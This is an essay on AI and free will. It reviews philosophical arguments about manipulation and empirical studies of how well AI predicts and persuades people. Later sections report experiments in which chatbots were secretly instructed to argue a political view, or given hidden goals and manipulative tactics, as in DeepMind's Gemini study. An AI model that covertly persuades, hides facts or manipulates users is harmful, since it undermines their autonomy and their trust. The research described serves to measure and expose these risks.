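3. Plum's family and community trained him strictly to reason in this selfish way when he was too young to resist. The training leads him to the same decision.
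4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true. The past and the laws of nature lead him to reason selfishly and to make the same decision.

IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, stresses in a summary of the argument that Plum meets compatibilists' conditions for responsibility in every version. Nobody forces him to do something he doesn't want to do. His decision fits his character, and he could have responded to a good enough reason to spare White.

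Pereboom expects readers to say that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists press the button. He then finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary deterministic case either, and that no one is responsible if determinism is true. The best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible, he says, is that causes beyond Plum's control produce his decision in every case.

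If this is right, the warning that AI will destroy free will needs rewording. The past already shapes everyone's choices. An AI that steered a voter would do the same thing openly, so it wouldn't take away any freedom she still had after her upbringing.

Compatibilists have two kinds of reply, which Michael McKenna named the soft line and the hard line. He defends the hard line. A soft-line reply finds a difference between manipulated Plum and ordinary Plum. Fischer, for example, says that to be responsible, a person must take ownership of how he makes decisions by coming to see himself as answerable for the actions that result. A man whose thoughts come from somebody else's button hasn't done that. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) goes further, arguing that the button interferes with Plum's ability to act intentionally at all. If so, he isn't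 responsible, but for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary people. Demetriou's *The Soft-line Solution* also concludes that the argument against compatibilism fails.

Pereboom can make the manipulation gentler, so that the button only tips Plum towards selfishness and leaves the rest of his thinking alone. But then it is less obvious that Plum isn't responsible. Bad news or a headache can also make a person briefly selfish, and people don't usually accept either as an excuse for murder.

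The soft line is harder to apply to the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at birth, because he has had decades to examine his character, act on it and take responsibility for it, as Fischer requires. A compatibilist could say that this Plum still differs from an ordinary person because his programmers intended the result, whereas natural causes involve no intention. Pereboom answers that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that came into existence by chance had done the same things to him.

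McKenna expects every soft-line reply to fail eventually, because the neuroscientists could always supply whatever condition a compatibilist says is missing. His hard-line reply argues in the opposite direction, starting with an ordinary man whose choices have causes, as everyone's would if determinism were true. It is far from obvious that this man isn't responsible. If no difference between the cases matters, it isn't obvious that manipulated Plum lacks responsibility either. The reply is consistent, but many people find it very hard to blame a man for a decision that followed from someone else pressing a button.

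A compatibilist can reasonably use both replies. The soft line works for the case where a button takes over Plum's thinking, and the hard line is more believable for the case of his upbringing. People already blame adults from brutal families somewhat less, and often blame the parents too, but they don't treat those adults as puppets. Plum's programmers could likewise share the blame, leaving Plum with some of it.

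Pereboom's story leaves open whether the neuroscientists would intervene again if Plum began to reconsider, and this matters a great deal for AI. Suppose Plum, after the button makes him selfish, remembers that White has small children. If the neuroscientists would press another button to stop this from changing his mind, he can't really respond to reasons, however normal his thinking looks. If they would leave him alone, he may still change his mind. An AI that keeps watching a person and blocks any second thoughts is much more like neuroscientists who would press another button than like an upbringing, which is over by the time the person decides.

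### A test for influence

Fischer and Ravizza's theory suggests a way to tell which influences make a person less free. It requires that the process behind her choice let her recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern others could understand, and act on at least some of them. The requirement for recognising reasons is stricter than the one for acting on them. A voter who would turn against a candidate over a bribe of £1,000 but not over one of £1 million doesn't meet it, because her responses don't form an understandable pattern.

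To apply this to an AI, we imagine that its influence stays the same but the facts change, so that the voter has a good reason to choose differently. We then ask whether that reason could still reach her and change her vote. If it couldn't because of the AI, the AI has bypassed her responsiveness to reasons and undermined her freedom in that choice. In the examples below, the AI's owner wants Baker to win, and Baker has taken bribes.

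| What the AI does | Could the bribes still change her vote? | Effect on her freedom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts her vote and tells nobody | Yes | None |
| Gives her true arguments for Baker and answers her questions honestly | Yes | None, even if it changes her mind |
| Fills her screen with frightening stories about crime | Yes, if she hears of them and stops to think | Reduced |
| Hides every report of the bribes | No, because she never hears of them | Lost on this point, though she reasons as well as ever |
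| Alters her brain so that she backs Baker whatever she learns | No | Lost |

Frankfurt's idle AI would switch on to protect Baker's vote if the bribes turned the voter against Baker, so in one sense the bribes couldn't change her vote. Fischer and Ravizza look only at the process that actually produces the choice. While the AI is idle, that process is her own thinking, which responds to reasons, so she passes their test, but she fails it if the AI switches on.

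A fake story about Adams differs from silence about Baker but does similar damage. The voter reasons well, responding to the story as she sensibly would if it were true. But the story is false, and if the AI also discredits every correction, she can't learn the facts. She still has the general ability to choose freely, but she has lost control over this choice. It would be strange to blame her for the vote as if she had known the truth.

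The test has to allow for degrees. Candidates can gain a few votes just from being first on the ballot, which isn't a reason to choose them, but people don't conclude that elections are unfree. This small push has the most effect on people who are nearly undecided, and any of them could overcome it by thinking for a minute. An influence does more harm when it would take a stronger reason to overcome it.

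Passing the test doesn't answer Pereboom's argument, since the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at birth might pass it too. The test can show whether an AI has made someone less free than she would otherwise have been, assuming she was free to begin with. Philosophers who reject that assumption can still use the test. A sceptic who follows Spinoza can treat the result as a measure of self-determination. A libertarian can accept the test and add that freedom also requires prior causes to leave the choice open.

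Even when an AI says only true things, it can be hard to judge whether it is bypassing a voter's reason. It may know ten thousand facts about the two candidates and show her the six most likely to win her over. Human advocates select facts too, and the voter may allow for that. The selection bypasses her reason if it works only because she never sees the other facts. Someone could check by showing her the most important facts the AI left out and asking her again whom she prefers.

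## How well machines can predict what a person will do

To pick the six facts most likely to win a voter over, an AI has to predict how she will respond to each. Harari's argument holds only if the AI knows her a little better than she knows herself. Companies have sold such predictions for years. Independent researchers have now tested some on large numbers of people, and the results depend heavily on what the machine predicts.

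### Right about groups, wrong about people

It is much easier to predict what a thousand people will do on average than what one of them will do, because their individual quirks largely cancel out. What happens in one person's life over several years is usually even harder to predict than her answer to a researcher's question, because it also depends on other people and on luck.

Suppose a town has 1,000 homeowners and 1,000 renters. A model predicts that 60% of the homeowners and 40% of the renters will vote for Adams over Baker, and on election day exactly 600 homeowners and 400 renters do. The forecast is perfect for both groups, but the model can't distinguish between people within each group. Its best prediction for individuals is Adams for every homeowner and Baker for every renter, which is wrong for 800 of the 2,000 people, compared with about 1,000 if each prediction were made by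 coin toss.

Researchers often score predictions with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, a model no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0, and a worse one has an R² below 0. If a vote for Adams counts as 1 and a vote for Baker as 0, the town's average is 0.5. Guessing the average is off by 0.5 for everybody, so the squared errors add up to 2,000 × 0.25, or 500. The town's model guesses 0.6 for a homeowner and 0.4 for a renter. It is off by 0.4 for 1,200 people and by 0.6 for the other 800, so its squared errors add up to 1,200 × 0.16 + 800 × 0.36, or 480. Its R² is 1 − 480/500, or 0.04.

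### Predicting a life

The best-known attempt to measure how predictable lives are is the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition whose results appeared in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, and had visited their homes, collecting 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families by the time the children were nine. The 160 teams received these data, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

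None of the teams predicted the outcomes well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether the child's main carer had been through a layoff. The winning entries were only slightly better than a model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They also tended to be wrong about the same children, such as those with unusually high or low grades.

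Predictions were also poor across a much larger set of outcomes. Matthew Salganik, who led the competition, and three other researchers have since tried 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. Their paper, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), reports a median R² of 0.03, slightly below the score of the imaginary town's model. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen models did no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01.

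A few outcomes were much more predictable. The R² was 0.62 for a teenager's height and 0.53 for household income. But a model that used only the child's sex and height at nine predicted height at fifteen almost as well as the winning model did. The parents' lives were also more predictable than the children's, perhaps because adults' lives are more settled.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods, so newer ones might do better. Some newer methods were tested in a Dutch competition, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the task. In one, teams had survey answers, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. In the other, a smaller group of teams had government registers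 covering the whole population, including about four million people whose outcomes they could learn from.

The organisers scored the entries with a measure called F1, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of predicted births that happened, and recall is the share of actual births that the model predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the best survey model predicted that someone would have a child, it was right 91% of the time (its precision), but it identified only 66% of the people who had one (its recall), for an F1 score of 0.76. The best register model scored 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but the register model also did worse when the organisers tried both on the same people. A large language model trained on the registers scored 0.57, slightly less than an older method.

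Some of the error came from chance events that no data about the couple could predict. Sivak and colleagues simulated couples whose plans were fully known and never changed, with chance determining when they conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. Even then, the best possible score on the survey task was between about 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births come from failed contraception. The real limit is probably lower, because people also lose jobs, fall in love and change their minds. But the gap between 0.76 and 0.86 suggests that better data or methods could still help.

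### Predicting choices in a laboratory

Psychology experiments are much simpler than everyday life. In a typical one, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and tries to work out which pays more. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a model that predicts such choices, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They took Llama, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people had made more than 10 million choices.

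The researchers then tested Centaur on people whose data it had not been trained on, a tenth of the participants in each experiment. Before each choice, Centaur was given the instructions and everything the participant had done so far, and it assigned a probability to each option. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the option the person chose, so lower is better, and a coin-toss guess between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, equivalent to giving the person's choice a probability of about 64% every time. Models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments averaged 0.56, equivalent to 57%, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. It also did better than competing models when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third slot machine.

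Other researchers doubted that Centaur had learned how people think. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, deleted the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur's predictions got worse, but it still beat the psychologists' models on all four. In two tasks it beat them even when given only the letters the person had pressed. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

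Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain how a model can predict well without behaving like a person. Suppose someone plays the better-paying of two slot machines and changes over after the payouts swap. A model that always predicts the person's previous choice will be right on every turn except the switch, but if it plays by itself, it will never switch. When the researchers let Centaur play by itself, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. A specialist model also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did on a card-sorting test that Centaur had not been trained on.

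Centaur can differ from people in other ways too. O'Grady (2025) reported critics' complaints that it remembers more digits and responds faster than people can. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without modelling cognition at all.

These criticisms matter a great deal to psychologists who want a theory of the mind, but they would matter less to a campaign, which can benefit from a shortcut as long as it works. The example of the switch should worry the campaign more. "She will vote as she did last time" is an excellent prediction for most voters at most elections, but it fails for those who change their vote, and they are the people a campaign most wants to find.

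### Copies of particular people

A "digital twin" is an AI model that is given information about one real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues made twins of 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which they have since updated with a much newer model. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views, and also filled in surveys. The researchers gave this material to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They withheld each person's answer to the question they were testing.

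People don't always agree with themselves, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Twin with only age, sex and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
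| Smaller model with the same material, also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. By that measure, the twin with the interview and surveys scores 72.8/79.5, or 92%, but giving everybody the most common answer scores 75%. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency the twin closes, which is about two-thirds. That is still impressive for a machine that has only an interview and surveys to work from. A fifth of the interview was enough for 67.1% accuracy. That is less than half an hour of talk, and many people have probably told a chatbot more.

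The twins did far worse when money was at stake. Participants played five games in which they could share money, trust a stranger or keep it all. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most detailed twins missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Assuming that everyone would behave like the average player gave an error of 0.28, and when people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how they act on it when they stand to gain. A voter's twin may therefore predict her answers to a pollster better than her use of a tax rebate.

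The same twins were better at predicting groups. Across five published experiments, the sizes of the simulated effects correlated closely with the real ones (0.92), though the typical simulated effect was about five times too large. Five experiments are too few to establish much, but the pattern resembles the one in the invented example of the town.

Digital twins did less well in a larger set of tests. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) had built twins of some 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, and reported that the twins predicted people's answers 87% as accurately as people repeated their own. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's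 range. On a scale of 1 to 7, answering 6 when the person says 5 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748 and twins that knew only demographic facts scored 0.746, so the hundreds of extra answers barely improved accuracy. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

The extra answers did help with ranking people. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics alone predict 3 for both. Twins given the extra answers might predict 3 and 5, which is no closer on average but correctly puts one person above the other. Correlation measures how well the predictions track such differences, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The fuller twins averaged 0.20, against about 0.15 for demographics alone, and did worse on political questions than on most others.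 Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much.

Differences in method may explain why Peng and colleagues and Park and colleagues got different results. Park's team used a more recent model and asked mostly about settled attitudes, after interviews and surveys on related subjects. Peng's team asked about unfamiliar situations. If the difference in questions explains the results, a digital twin should do well when a question resembles something the person has already discussed and poorly when it doesn't.

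Companies that want to influence people usually have purchase records, loyalty-card data and scattered survey answers rather than a two-hour interview with each person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that published studies had not yet used such data to build digital twins. The best results therefore come from people who cooperated, and may overstate how well an ordinary advertiser can predict behavior now.

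### Why forecasting the news is a different task

AI is now about as good as the best human forecasters at predicting public events. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had fallen to 0.26 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Four professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

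Other comparisons give similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own test. De Neufville had written that AI couldn't compete with the best humans. He changed his mind a year later, in August, when AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

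These forecasters answer questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Thousands of people's decisions go into that number, so their quirks cancel out. Past deliveries are on record, and journalists and analysts publish whatever they learn. Nobody publishes analysis of whether a particular voter will change her mind about Baker.

A tie with the best humans also doesn't show how predictable the events are. Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record would be unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun will rise, so it only makes sense to compare forecasters with one another. But an AI could match a voter's closest friends at predicting her next job and still usually be wrong.

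### Chaos

Better data and cleverer models will improve these results, but in some systems there is a limit to how much improvement they can buy. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Nobody can measure anything perfectly, so every forecast starts with a small error. If the error doubles in each period of length *d*, then after a time *t* it is:

error after time *t* = starting error × 2^(*t*/*d*)

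Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every day, and that the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 10 degrees. If the starting error is a hundredth of a degree, the error after ten days is 0.01 × 2¹⁰, or just over 10 degrees, so the forecast lasts ten days. An eleven-day forecast needs instruments twice as precise. A thirty-day forecast needs them to be about a million times as precise, measuring the temperature everywhere to within a hundred-millionth of a degree. Intelligence can't supply that precision, and the limit would exist even if determinism were true and the forecaster knew every law of nature. Unlike the paradox of predictability, this limit doesn't depend on anyone hearing the forecast.

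Some sceptics think chaos in the brain would stop even a superintelligence from predicting people, and so make them harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody has established how far this affects a whole brain's decisions. A lifelong supporter of a candidate will probably vote for that candidate even if one of her neurons fires differently that morning. Chaos is more likely to matter when someone is evenly torn, or when events depend on an accident, such as who she sits next to on a train. In many chaotic systems, averages also stay predictable when single events aren't. Forecasters know that July will be warmer than January in the northern hemisphere, even though they can't predict the weather for a particular day next July.

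The best reply is that controlling a system doesn't require forecasting it far ahead. Good pinball players can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but they watch it, hit it when it comes near, and try to keep it where they can hit it again. In the temperature example, a hypothetical machine could measure the weather to within a hundredth of a degree every day and push it back on course. The error would grow to two hundredths by the next day, and the machine would correct it. It could keep this up for a year with instruments that couldn't forecast two weeks ahead. The pushes could be tiny, because in a chaotic system small pushes have large effects.

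This reply seems right, and it means people should worry about machines that can steer a person without predicting her choices far ahead. An AI that couldn't predict a voter's choice a year ahead might still talk to her every evening, notice what had moved her, and adjust what it said. But it would have to stay in touch with her, since its influence would become less predictable if she spent a month without her phone. It would also have to know how she would respond to its attempts to persuade her, and to influence her more than her friends, the other campaign and her own second thoughts did.

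### Whether machines know people better than they know themselves

The Dutch competition is the closest here to a direct test, because the survey had asked people whether and when they meant to have a child. A model that used only those answers scored 0.64 and beat most of the entries. The best model, which also used other facts about the people, scored 0.76. In another analysis, adding a prediction from government registers to the best survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68, so the registers contained useful information missing from the survey answers.

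The machine has arguably met the standard of "a little better than you know yourself" for births. But its performance dropped substantially when the organisers removed people's stated intentions from the data, so it predicted better than people's own plans only when it had those plans as input. A person also usually knows more about her future than she can put into one survey answer.

AI hasn't predicted people's opinions better than they can themselves. A person's answer from two weeks ago matches her present one 79.5% of the time, and the best model's prediction matches it 75.2% of the time. The test is hard for the model, which never saw her earlier answer to the question, but predicting someone better than she can herself ought to be hard. Whether AI can do this for choices in the laboratory is an open question, because Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with psychologists' models and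 not with what participants expected to do. Machines are bad at predicting most of how a young person's life will go, though the young person might do no better.

All these tests concern what people will do, but Harari also thinks machines will understand why they do it. None of these results settles that second claim, because someone can predict a voter's choice perfectly and be wrong about her reasons.

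A campaign can benefit from predictions that fall far short of his standard. In the town of homeowners and renters, 1,000 leaflets would reach 600 of Baker's supporters if sent to renters, compared with about 500 if sent at random. Across a country, that could save a lot of money, even though the campaign would learn almost nothing about any particular renter from the model.

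## How far machines can change what people think and do

A message that reaches the right person still has to change their mind. Researchers have measured how well AI can change people's minds, mostly by having chatbots argue with tens of thousands of people. The implications for free will depend on whether the AI gave people reasons, lied to them or exploited a weakness, such as fear or a lapse of attention.

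### What a point is worth

A persuasion experiment usually starts by asking people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then pick some of them at random to talk to a chatbot that argues for the statement. The others, the control group, talk to a chatbot about something harmless, such as autumn. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in other ways, so the chatbot's arguments probably caused any difference between their answers. Some researchers ask again weeks later to see how much of the effect has lasted.

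If the first group ends up 10 points higher than the control group, the average effect is 10 points. Among 1,000 voters, that could mean everyone moved by 10 points, or 100 moved by 100 points and the rest didn't move. The average also doesn't show how many would vote differently, since a voter who goes from 20 to 30 is still opposed, but one who goes from 45 to 55 has changed sides. Some researchers therefore count the people who change sides and report that in points too, with one point meaning 10 people in every 1,000.

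In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) measured both people's support for a candidate and how they would vote if the election were that day. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect on support at 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues did the same in Canada and Poland in 2025.

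| Candidate the chatbot backed | Extra votes per 1,000 people, compared with 1,000 whose chatbot backed the rival |
| --- | --- |
| Harris (US) | 31 |
| Trump (US) | 22 |
| Carney (Canada) | 84 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 98 |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | 95 |
| Nawrocki (Poland) | 63 |

These figures combine the effects of persuasion in opposite directions. Comparing the Americans' answers before and after the conversation gives about 21 extra votes for Harris and 14 for Trump. Political advertising probably shifts fewer than 10 votes in 1,000, according to Vargiu and Nai. These are votes people said they would cast, since nobody saw their ballots. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, so the chatbots didn't succeed by hiding their purpose.

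### Debaters, canvassers and a charity

A chatbot can be more persuasive than an advert but less persuasive than a good human advocate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued about British policy issues by text message with people who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

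| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points out of 100 | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. In coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers estimated individual effects for 275 of the humans, and none did better than the AI's average.

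In the fourth experiment, people could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. But only about 6 more people in 100 gave anything after talking with the AI than after talking with a canvasser. The rest of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, so if its facts were right, it gave people a reason to donate.

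The rules favoured the machine. Canvassers usually meet people face to face, but here they had to type, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared answers. Voters also often hear political arguments from people they know, who might be more persuasive than any of these strangers.

The effects faded too. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had given more to charity after talking to the AI were no more generous with a new bonus than the control group.

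A change in opinion also isn't a reliable sign of a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that their effects on attitudes and actions were correlated. An AI might persuade the voter to prefer Baker without getting her to vote, or get someone to sign a petition they still disagree with.

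### Why chatbots persuade

The AI's main advantage over the debaters was its writing speed. It answered in under a second with messages of about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. On policy issues, across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed more minds.

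An earlier and much larger study had similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They gave the models eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Lin and colleagues found something similar in Canada. They compared votes for Poilievre before and after the conversation, and the gain fell from 72 to 25 per 1,000 when they told the chatbot to avoid facts.

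Knowing the person mattered far less. In the 2025 project, giving models information about the participant, such as age, party and reasons for holding an opinion, added less than half a point on average and never more than one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that messages tailored to the reader weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results count against Harari's view that machines gain power over people by knowing them better than they know themselves. But a chatbot could learn far more than a dozen facts from years of private conversations with someone, and that information might add more to its persuasiveness.

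How developers train a model matters more. In the 2025 project, two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. The researchers also trained a model to judge which of 12 possible replies would change someone's mind most. Using it to choose replies raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, and a campaign with little money could do the same. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts, and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

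Persuasion that relies on factual claims can still mislead people, since only about 81% of the claims in the 2025 project were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model told to produce many claims seems to run out of true ones. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

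Even so, a voter who changes her mind partly because of false claims has lost some control over her choice, and she is unlikely to notice. In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

It is also unclear whether 37 claims persuade a voter by giving her reasons. They may, either because each claim adds a little to the case or because a longer list is more likely to include the argument that matters to her. But she may simply take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims come to one every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. If the number alone impresses her, the AI is exploiting a weakness even when every claim is true. These experiments can't separate the explanations. One way to find out would be to give people the same claims in writing,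 with a few days to check them, and see whether they still changed their minds.

### Why covert persuasion did so little

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to argue with a chatbot. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, one of Lin's co-authors, points out that a chatbot can persuade only those who engage with it. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to wait for them to bring up the subject.

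Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's political views. They built a chatbot service and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. It could do this only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of those groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

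Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on paying every adult $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and one open conversation moved it by 21. These are percentages of people, because the researchers treated the question like a referendum, counting support as a yes and any other answer, including a neutral one, as a no. Among 1,000 voters, the open conversation would win the chatbot's side about 210 votes and the covert argument about 10. The estimate for covert argument is very uncertain, and the real effect could be anything from a loss of 16 votes to a gain of 37.

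A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, showed that covert argument had a small effect that was probably real. It moved people by 0.05 on a scale of 1 to 5, while the open conversation moved them by 0.49, so the gap is closer to ten to one than twenty-one to one.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. Four in ten people never saw the topic mentioned. When the chatbot did mention it, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But the effect was still small after the researchers adjusted for people who never saw the topic mentioned, and users whose earlier conversations suggested more chances to raise it saw the argument more often without being any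 more persuaded.

Timing may also have widened the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some people in the covert group had last heard the argument weeks before. In the 2025 project, around 60% of the effect of an open conversation had faded after a month. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point effect would have lasted.

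The chatbot was much more persuasive when people were already discussing the subject, so secrecy itself was not the main obstacle. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to take a favourable view in some of the conversations. This moved opinion about five times as far as the covert argument about basic income, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. A voter who asks a chatbot about Adams and Baker gives it a similar opportunity, but such questions are rare. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%.

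Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, though they didn't use it less during the experiment. They had known beforehand that they might see persuasive messages. The chatbot gave them reasons but didn't disclose its purpose, so they couldn't be as wary as they would be with a salesman. That makes it a greater threat to autonomy than an open argument, even though it changed far fewer minds.

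The experiment tested a chatbot that added arguments, not one that left things out. A chatbot that omits Baker's bribes when the voter asks about him doesn't have to change the subject or say anything suspicious. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's answers become more political. Outsiders could check for omissions only if they already knew what the answer should include.

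### Tricks and traps

Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, money and health with people in Britain, America and India. They told it to use manipulative tactics in some conversations and not to deceive anyone in others. A control group read information cards instead. The study had 10,101 participants.

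The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well it succeeded. An AI can therefore try to manipulate someone and fail, or succeed mainly through ordinary arguments. Counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to measure the danger, though a voter could reasonably object to them even if they didn't work.

An older experiment came closer to hacking in Harari's sense. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained an AI on the choices of 484 people until it could imitate how people learn from rewards. They then trained a second AI to steer the first, and used it to try to steer the choices of 157 new people.

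The players repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and sometimes won a cent. The AI set in advance which squares would pay in each round. It had to give both squares exactly 25 rewards over the whole game, so neither was better. It aimed to make people prefer one of them. In simulations, it rewarded that target square early on and, once players had settled on it, used up the other square's rewards when they were unlikely to choose it. The new players chose the target square 70% of the time.

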